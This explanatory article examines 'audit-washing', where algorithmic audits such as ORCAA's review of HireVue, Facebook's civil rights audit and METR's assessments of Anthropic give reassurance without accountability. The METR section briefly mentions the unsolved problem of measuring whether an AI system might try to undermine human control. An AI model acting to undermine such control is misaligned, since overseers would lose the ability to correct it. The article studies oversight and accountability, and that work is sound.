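# Audit-washing: when algorithmic audits give reassurance without accountability

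## What audit-washing means and how an audit can mislead

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, evaluates an automated decision system against stated criteria. The system might rank job applicants, match faces to police photographs or choose what people see on a social network. The criteria might concern bias, accuracy, privacy or compliance with a particular law. Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit to claim that such a system is lawful, fair or safe. It produces false assurance, which is confidence that the audit's evidence does not support.

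Most critics of audit-washing want better audits rather than fewer, and some sell audits themselves. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discussed where auditing improves outcomes and where it risks creating a false sense of security. O'Neil is the chief executive of ORCAA, an auditing firm.

An audit differs from ordinary testing in its purpose. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Accountability means being answerable for a system and its effects, with consequences for falling short. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) divides it into three powers that an outside body, such as a regulator or an electorate, must hold: to request information, to discuss it with whoever is responsible, and to impose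 a sanction. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." An audit mostly serves the first two powers, so its effect depends on what others do with the findings. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only a subset led to the consequences their authors sought.

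### Who conducts the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's contract with the auditee, the organisation whose system is being audited. In a first-party audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. In a second-party audit, the auditee hires an outside contractor. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the auditee. ProPublica's journalists were third-party auditors when they showed in 2016 that a commercial score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Employees have the most access to the system but usually publish the least. Third-party auditors can publish freely, but they have to work with whatever information they can get.

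Lawmakers often call an auditor "independent" or "third-party" even when the audited organisation hires and pays it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an independent organisation. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the platform appoints that organisation itself. The rules forbid fees that depend on the result and exclude some conflicts of interest, but the platform may still choose the firm that already audits its accounts. Under the definitions above, this is a second-party audit, and Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform.

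Researchers do not use the terms consistently either. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply "third party" to "ostensibly independent" bodies brought in to do an audit, including a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Costanza-Chock and colleagues themselves describe the audits under New York City's hiring law as third-party. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has passed a third-party audit unless they know who chose the auditor and who paid.

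### The case for auditing from inside

Much of the later criticism builds on *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a paper written mostly by Google employees that recommended first-party audits. It argued that outside auditors tend to test a product after its launch, when it may already have harmed people, and that they see only its outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. An employee can read the design documents, interview the engineers and raise a problem while there is still time to abandon the product.

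Their procedure, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy and two imaginary clients. One client runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, confirm which principles the company has promised to follow and look at comparable products. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out the possible harms and their severity. The photo booth's possible harms seem limited to annoyance and the exclusion of some customers, while the screening tool's include a child's death or the separation of a family.

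During mapping, the auditors record who built what, interview the engineers, chart the system and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. They don't test anything at this stage. The screening tool can raise false alarms, which overwhelm staff and may split families that could have recovered, or miss cases, which leaves a child injured or dead. The smile detector now looks less harmless, since its failures would disproportionately affect autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

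Next the auditors collect the development records and check them against a list. The most important are the model card, which describes a model's intended use and performance, and the datasheet, which describes the training data and how the developers gathered it. If a document is missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it. The smile detector's datasheet shows that 77.8 per cent of the people in its training photographs were 45 or younger.

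In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They feed the smile detector images designed to confuse it, and run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then chart each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's promises and agree a mitigation plan with the engineers. A design history file records the decisions, and a summary report condenses it. The photo booth can go ahead once the engineers have retrained the model on more varied faces and switched the smile trigger off by default. The decision on the screening tool is harder, and the company may stall or cancel the project.

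Both clients are imaginary, so the examples show what a careful internal audit would produce but are not evidence that any company has produced one. For want of agreed standards, Raji and colleagues measure each product against the company's own AI principles, though they acknowledge that critics find such principles vague and short on accountability. A company that follows the procedure therefore sets its own standard and judges itself against it. Raji and colleagues warn that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and that audits could become "acts of reputation management". Their advice that auditors stay mindful of their own and their employer's biases is a weak safeguard, but they also describe internal audits as one part of a broader system of checks. Two years later, Raji, Xu and colleagues gave reasons to want the other checks, citing Google's dismissal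 of internal researchers who had criticised large language models and reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

### How an audit produces false assurance

*AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) sets out the charge of audit-washing most fully. Its argument starts from the word "audit", which has no settled meaning for algorithms and can refer to a questionnaire that a company fills in about itself or to months of outside investigation. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) had already observed that people use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

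Because the word "audit" is so loose, outsiders who hear that a system has passed one cannot tell what the auditor did, and often cannot see the report. They may still give the company credit, because they know the word from finance, where audits have earned trust over decades. American law has required audited accounts from public companies since the 1930s, a recognised body sets the accounting standards, and an auditor who misses a misstatement can face legal liability. Goodman and Trehu call it "fanciful" to expect algorithmic audits to work the same way yet. A company can nevertheless benefit from that trust. In the words of the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the policy-institute edition of the same paper, it can "claim credit without doing the work".

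The two authors reduce the problem to four questions: who conducts the audit, what they examine, why, and how.

An auditor who is not independent of the client has something to lose. Contractors may hope for more work from the same client, and a nondisclosure agreement can let the client control what the public learns. HireVue, which makes hiring software, required readers to accept such an agreement before seeing its audit report. But independence may matter less in some cases. Under a 2021 bill in Washington, DC, businesses would audit their own algorithms for discrimination. The German Marshall Fund paper suggests this might be enough, because civil rights law already defines illegal discrimination and the city's attorney general would receive the results.

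The "what" of an audit is its scope, meaning which parts of a system, which harms and which period the auditor examines. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, describe an employer that uses one tool to invite applications and another to rank the résumés. An audit could find no gender bias in the ranking tool, but the shortlist would still be skewed if the first tool invited mostly men. The settings used in a test also matter. Vecchione and colleagues recall that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used its recommended confidence threshold of 99 per cent. The ACLU had used the default of 80 per cent, which was probably closer to what customers used. An audit at the recommended setting could have been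 accurate, but the public would have learned little from it about the product in use.

The "why" of an audit is its objective, which determines the standard it applies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, often requires companies that settle privacy cases to obtain outside assessments, which measure a company against its own goals. The German Marshall Fund paper cites the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who found that success in these assessments bore little relation to good privacy practice. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it over its services. Independence alone could not have prevented this, because the assessor came from outside the company.

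The remaining question is how the audit is done, which covers its methods and the audit standard. An audit standard is a set of agreed written requirements for how to do an audit and what it must establish. Without one, each auditor can pick a convenient measure, and nobody can compare the results. Terzis and colleagues point out that under the Digital Services Act, the platform itself first formulates the benchmarks for its audit. An auditor who thinks the benchmarks need work can attach comments and still give a positive opinion. Audits can also mislead when a standard exists. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that analyses DNA evidence, extends the idea of audit-washing to standards themselves. It argues that auditors can satisfy the wording of a standard without achieving what its drafters wanted, and that their work then gains credibility from the standard.

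The name follows greenwashing and ethics-washing, in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability or ethics through cosmetic steps. The accounting scholar Michael Power gave an older account, which doesn't depend on anyone cheating, in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He described how auditing had spread from company accounts into much of British public life. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control, and that the ritual gives comfort whether or not anyone has learned much. On the German Marshall Fund paper's reading, the Digital Services Act works somewhat similarly, because auditors must verify that a platform has assessed its own risks but need not assess those risks themselves.

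### Auditing a tool that should not exist

Better answers to the four questions would not satisfy critics who hold that auditing a tool at all concedes that it deserves to exist. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this point through satire. In it, an invented company uses an algorithm to find elderly people with few social ties and render them into food. The researchers audit the algorithm for demographic fairness and find that it selects 44.6 per cent of white men but as few as 0.7 per cent of some other groups. After the engineers add 3,000 more people to the data, the rates even out at between 41 and 57 per cent, which makes the system much fairer by the chosen measure but means that it kills far more people.

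Real cases can have the same structure. Sloane and colleagues discuss software that claims to judge a candidate's trustworthiness from facial expressions on video. An auditor could establish that it scores men and women alike, but a tool can do that and still be worthless for everyone, and the science behind this claim has largely failed. Developers often limit an audit's scope in advance, usually to bias across legally protected groups, so the auditor doesn't examine the tool's premise and the tool appears validated. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects to audits as a policy, warning that they risk entrenching the technology industry's power and drawing attention away from structural responses.

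An audit can also end a project. Raji and colleagues list abandonment among the possible outcomes. Their scoping stage includes an ethical review of the intended use, so the auditor can ask whether anyone should build the product before asking how well it works. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

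This answers the objection only in part. Amazon's reviewers found unequal treatment, which audits are good at finding, and the company could drop its own project. A tool that scored both sexes equally but rested on a worthless premise might well have passed the same review. The objection is strongest when a company commissions an audit of a product already on sale and limits it to bias, because the auditor is then not asked whether the product should exist.

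### Three failures under one name

The term "audit-washing" conflates three failures that need different remedies. One is a poor audit, in which the auditor examined too little or used too lenient a measure, so the evidence doesn't support a reassuring conclusion. Better standards and fuller access would help.

A company's claim can mislead even when the audit or method behind it is sound. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to an accuracy test devised by the ACLU. Raji, Xu and colleagues describe this as a company using good results to disguise deeper failures. The accuracy result did not address the legal actions Clearview faced in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had obtained its photographs. A better accuracy test would not have made the claim less misleading, but a rule requiring companies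 to publish an audit's scope along with its result might have.

A company can also ignore a sound audit. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit was public and severe, and the company declined to promise every change the auditors wanted. The report would not have falsely reassured anyone who read it. If the public was misled, it was because Facebook took credit for commissioning the audit, and the remedy would be to give someone the power to compel changes.

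Evidence of one of these failures does not prove the others. A company whose audit had a narrow scope may have described it truthfully, and a report that management shelved may have been excellent.

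## What individual audits show

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews and online games. Its 2020 audit is a useful first test of the charge of audit-washing because outsiders can compare the auditor's report with the company's announcement. The two differ on how much the audit covered.

### Two audits of hiring tools

O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, audited HireVue in April and May 2020. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classifies ORCAA as a second-party auditor, although the firm's report does not mention a fee.

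ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) says the audit covered one use of one HireVue product, the ready-made assessments that employers give to students and other early-career candidates. The software scored each candidate on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. HireVue chose this use case after ORCAA encouraged it to pick a "challenging" one. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict a particular client's sales figures or staff turnover. To judge accuracy, ORCAA asked whether the software gave the scores that a trained reviewer or a psychometric test would have given, but not whether high scorers turned out to be good at the job.

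ORCAA based its audit on HireVue's records and on conversations with the company's data scientists and lawyers, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked these people how the system could fail and arranged their concerns in a grid. The two firms then discussed which concerns were most pressing and what HireVue would do about them.

On bias, the report mostly describes tests that HireVue ran itself. The company divides the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest. If 70 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men pass, the ratio is 0.93. HireVue sees no evidence of a meaningful gap when the ratio is above 0.8 in a large enough sample, in line with the four-fifths rule in American guidelines on employment discrimination. It will not release an assessment that clearly fails this test and shows a statistically significant gap. ORCAA concluded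 that every assessment met the main legal standard, but it published no ratios, so a reader cannot tell whether a model scored 0.98 or 0.81.

ORCAA's audit of HireVue found one new problem. HireVue sent about 5 per cent of videos to human reviewers because the answers contained too little for the software to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough of them and began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA did not report what scores the short answers then received, so the change could have helped or hurt these candidates.

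HireVue completed a few other improvements after the audit, including clearer instructions and free practice tests for students, and listed about ten more tasks as planned or in progress. Its main safeguards against biased scores were in place before the audit. ORCAA acknowledged that it took the company's word for all of this, but it was less cautious in its conclusion, where it called the voluntary audit "evidence that HireVue cares about issues of fairness and bias".

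In a January press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA had written "The assessments" in a report about one product, and the bracketed word made the conclusion sound as if it applied to all of HireVue's products. HireVue also called the audited use case "representative", although ORCAA had warned that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

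Few readers could have spotted the difference at the time. When ORCAA announced the audit, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed readers to HireVue for the report, and HireVue made them agree not to share it. A critic whose article Low (2021) reposted had read the report but could not quote it because of this agreement. The critic accused HireVue of "misleading phrasing" and noted that the audit had not examined the products that had drawn criticism, including facial analysis and predictions of job performance.

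The audit deserves little credit for HireVue's decision to stop using facial analysis, although Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) presented the two events together. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun earlier, and HireVue's *Industry leadership* attributes it to the company's own research, which found that visual data added little to what language already predicted. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told Fortune that HireVue was always looking for bias in its data and that only about a fifth of customers used the predictive feature. HireVue could also cite a second audit, dated October 2020 and published by the company (HireVue, 2021), which had a section on fairness and test bias. These points do not address the complaint that the press release overstated what ORCAA had found.

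The audit of pymetrics, another company that screens candidates, had almost the opposite strengths. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes how Wilson, Mislove and colleagues (2021) examined the company's code and tested its software on deliberately biased data. They presented their full method and results at an academic conference on fairness and accountability, so other researchers could check the test for mistakes.

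But pymetrics funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When the company marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many researchers in the conference's community objected in an open letter. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that they objected to the label and to the company's relationship with the auditors, rather than to any error in the tests. The paper drew on interviews with both sides of the comparison, including O'Neil and two pymetrics executives.

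An outsider could learn more about the software from the pymetrics audit than from ORCAA's, even though the company was more involved in it. ORCAA did not list its client as an author, but it relied on the client's tests and assurances, and the client controlled who could read the report. A buyer who asked only whether the auditor was independent might have preferred ORCAA's audit, although it was less informative.

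### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook's audit is harder to call audit-washing, because the auditors were severe and their reports were public. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, led the work with Megan Cacace, a partner at Relman Colfax. They published a series of reports, ending with an 89-page one in July 2020. The German Marshall Fund paper discusses the audit at length to illustrate the limits of self-audits and second-party audits, but acknowledges that these auditors showed the necessary independence.

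Murphy and Cacace mostly examined Facebook's policies and enforcement rather than its algorithms. They covered hate speech, voter suppression, advertising and misinformation about elections and Covid-19. They described Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights" and its general approach as "too reactive and piecemeal". They looked only at the United States, when Facebook also faced serious questions about its conduct elsewhere. Human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing a separate assessment for India.

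Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, called the findings "the beginning of the journey, not the end" and promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Rashad Robinson, the president of the civil rights group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to "a road map without a vehicle". The journalist Casey Newton thought the recommendations were too modest. He argued that Facebook could adopt every one and still leave nearly every dilemma to one person's judgement.

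Accounts differ on what the Facebook audit changed. The German Marshall Fund paper asks whether an audit can count as a success when its most concrete outcome is a vague promise, and notes that whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 revived the same criticisms. But the paper also reports that the auditors acknowledged new policies against voter suppression and the hiring of a senior civil rights official. Murphy wrote in 2021 that Facebook's later crisis had overshadowed "important and groundbreaking tangible outcomes". She had led the audit and had a reason to defend it, but the policies and the hire described in the paper are more than a vague promise.

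Headlines focused on the damning findings, so any goodwill Facebook gained by commissioning the audit came with bad publicity. The audit had no standard fixed in advance, and nobody had the power to make the company comply.

### Audits with public authority behind them

Legally requiring an audit does not necessarily fix this. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to obtain the privacy assessment that Hoofnagle criticised. Court rulings from the period the assessment covered suggested that the company had violated federal wiretapping laws. The assessor may still have made no mistake. The problem was that the regulator had required an easy test, since a privacy programme can meet a company's own goals while a product breaks the law.

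The Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent public body that audits the Dutch state, asks harder questions. It does not depend on fees from the agencies it examines, and it publishes the framework it uses to judge their algorithms. In 2022 it found that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met its basic requirements. Examples from the framework, quoted in the German Marshall Fund paper, range from decision trees that set benefit payments to face recognition software that searches a suspect's phone for evidence of human trafficking.

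The Netherlands Court of Audit judged all nine algorithms against published requirements, so readers could see which ones an agency had missed and had some reason to trust the three passes. HireVue's customers had no failed cases to compare its result with. The Dutch approach may be hard to apply to companies, however, because a state auditor has an established right to inspect public bodies, while ORCAA and Facebook's auditors could see only what their clients agreed to show them.

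### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Access is also the central issue in a more recent assessment, published in November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI systems. METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Such a speed-up could make capabilities advance faster than a company can prepare for them. Anthropic reports on this risk and has an early warning threshold for it.

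METR did this work without a fee. METR states on its website that it relies mainly on donations, has "not accepted funding from AI companies" and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use extensive free access to their models. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic supplied such access for this assessment. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

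The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

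METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR is hard to place among the usual kinds of auditor because it received no money but accepted limits on publication that an outsider with no agreement would not face.

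METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Unlike readers of HireVue's press release, METR's readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still cannot check the central conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Redactions mattered less in an earlier METR exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the text said otherwise.

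In October, Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it is better to let evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

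METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public more than once. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, METR found that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

The disagreement over the August report was narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) shows that much of the disagreement was about wording. In its public report, Anthropic described the boost AI gave its research as significant but less than a doubling.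 METR could also read a private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator without access to the private report could not have compared the two versions.

Critics have doubted that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR had too few staff, that they were too close socially to the people they assessed, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The later November reviews are evidence that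 these ties do not keep METR quiet, but they do not address whether Anthropic could revoke its authority. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give the missing evidence to a body the company cannot dismiss.

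METR also had no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on METR's staff, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science was not yet mature enough to support talk of "auditing". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about the risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and redactions make that judgement harder for others to assess.

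### What chosen cases can establish

These audits became well known because companies tend to publicise audits they expect to help them, and critics write about the ones that look bad. An audit that stays private and leads to a quiet repair is unlikely to get attention from either. One well-documented case is still enough to prove that a failure can happen, and the gap between ORCAA's report and HireVue's press release proves that a company can make misleading claims about an audit.

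More cases of the same kind would not show how often audits give false assurance. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many audits companies commissioned over the same period, including those that nobody outside has seen. The Dutch result gives the share of examined government algorithms that fell short, which is a different measure.

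## What auditors report and what experiments show

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini tried to describe the whole field, not just its best-known cases. (A later version of the paper also credits Harvey and Czernuszenko.) They listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits, held ten interviews with leading figures, and sent an anonymous survey to contacts at every organisation on the list. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

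### What auditors say about their work

Many auditors said they could not make anyone act on their findings. Of 43 who answered questions about what they lacked, 28 (65 per cent) had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53 per cent) had no power to require changes before a system went into use. Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. This figure may make the problem sound worse than it is, because it seems to count anyone who has ever had a recommendation refused, even if clients accepted nearly all the others.

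When the researchers asked for a link to their audit process, seven of 43 auditors linked to some documentation and only four linked to audit results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from doing so. O'Neil told the researchers that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me". The survey probably understates how much auditors publish, since linking to an audit would have identified the respondent. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclose their results.

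Only 7 per cent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, which supports Goodman and Trehu's complaint that nobody can compare audits. Auditors also concentrated on what they could measure. More than three-quarters checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. Nineteen of 46 called it critical to involve the people most at risk, and two of them linked to evidence that they had done so.

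No first-party auditor reported lacking access to data or technical details, compared with 58 per cent of second-party auditors and 50 per cent of third-party auditors. This fits the argument for internal audits that Raji and her Google colleagues made when they proposed SMACTR. It also suggests that a contract with the company does not guarantee much access. But the three groups had at most 12, 16 and 11 people, so one person's answer could move any of these percentages by at least six points.

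Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited as their biggest obstacle, ahead of cost. This seems to conflict with the charge of audit-washing, since more companies would presumably want an audit if it reliably gave them easy credibility. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, said that many legal teams think a company is safer from legal inquiry if it doesn't know how much its models discriminate. These companies apparently expect an audit to find problems. Others may still look for a lenient auditor, and a survey of auditors is unlikely to show how many do.

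The sample is too small and too narrow to give reliable rates for the industry. Ninety respondents were in the United States, 34 were in the United Kingdom or the European Union, and Africa, Asia and South America had one each. Auditors described their own work and their clients' behaviour, and nobody checked what they reported. They also stand to gain from laws that require audits. They replied before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the survey provides little evidence about how companies audit the chatbots and agents that came later.

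### What the respondents wanted

The paper makes six recommendations. Governments should require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards. Companies should tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and should disclose the main audit findings so that others can review them. Auditors should consider real-world harm, using standard systems for reporting incidents, and should involve the people a system is most likely to hurt. The field should evaluate auditors formally and consider accrediting them.

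Most auditors lacked a commitment to fix the problems they found, and none of the paper's six headline recommendations would give them one. The paper adds that regulators should develop ways to make audits lead to change, but it leaves the details open.

Of the 152 respondents, 95 per cent supported mandatory audits, with 53 per cent wanting them only for high-stakes systems and 42 per cent for all systems. The paper sometimes presents the 95 per cent figure as the view of auditors, but most respondents had never worked on an audit.

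Accreditation of auditors was much less popular, and 75 respondents ranked it last among 13 possible measures. Certificates for AI systems that had passed an audit also ranked near the bottom. Costanza-Chock and colleagues acknowledge that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. They still think it worth considering, because many auditors doubted that their peers were rigorous.

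Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define what an audit involves (47 per cent) or only provide standards and guidelines (53 per cent). O'Sullivan feared that if a law required "audits" without defining them, "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses" would appear to supply them. O'Neil feared that lawmakers would write a definition and "it'll be too narrow". Both sold audits and worried about audit-washing. A vague law would let a company hire a sham auditor, while a narrow one would let it pass a real test that missed the important harms.

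### An experiment with pollution auditors

The survey cannot establish whether auditors would report more honestly if their clients stopped choosing and paying them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants hired and paid the auditors, so these were second-party auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definition, despite the paper's title.

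The system had strong formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 plants around its two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

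- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit to 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat the measurements at some plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the rules.

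The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants' (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

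The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was only slightly over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty, which gives some support to AI auditors' complaint that nobody has to act on their findings.

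The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They argue that higher pay would have done little without the repeat visits, since an auditor could have kept the money without reporting more accurately. The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked all at once, but weaker evidence for a law that only stops companies from choosing their own auditors.

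### How far an algorithm resembles a factory

AI auditors who depend on their clients for work face much the same temptation as Gujarat's pollution auditors, but the remedy may be harder to copy. Repeat visits worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chemical at the same outlet a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit.

Some measurements of algorithms come close to this. A second auditor with HireVue's data could recalculate the pass rates for men and women, and would detect any made-up figures. Fairness in a broader sense is harder to check. *Who Audits the Auditors?* quotes Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, as saying that "you can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time", so somebody has to decide which measure suits the case. Two honest auditors could choose different measures, and repeating their tests would not show which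 choice was right.

Gujarat's auditors also had a fixed list of pollutants to measure. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, describes a case in which a public body left an important measurement off its list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition software, but for years it did not compare error rates between demographic groups. It began to do so after outside researchers published an audit called *Gender Shades*, and found that people of Asian and African American descent were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Unlike a hired auditor, the institute did not depend on a client's goodwill, and repeating its earlier tests would only have confirmed the results it already had.

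The experiment therefore addresses only part of the audit-washing charge. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, and random checks are a good way to catch that. Random checks would not have helped with HireVue, because a second audit could have confirmed all of ORCAA's findings without making the company's announcement any less misleading.

Raji and colleagues looked for lessons in a wider range of audits, including those of company accounts, nursing homes, children's toys and organic food. They compared how each system chooses what to audit, keeps auditors independent, gives them access and legal protection, sets professional standards, and deals with the results. The systems varied widely, especially in who did the auditing and who paid. But nearly all had specific standards, and all gave auditors some way to see confidential information, whereas many of the AI auditors in the 2022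 survey had neither.

*Outsider Oversight* also warns against one popular model, audits of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. These audits cover topics from carbon emissions to executive pay, and their standards are so loose that a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk". An audit that promises to establish whether an AI system is "ethical" or "trustworthy" is more like an ESG audit than a test for airborne particles. An audit that checks one error rate, at a stated setting, against a published limit would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat.

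### Whether an audit label raises trust

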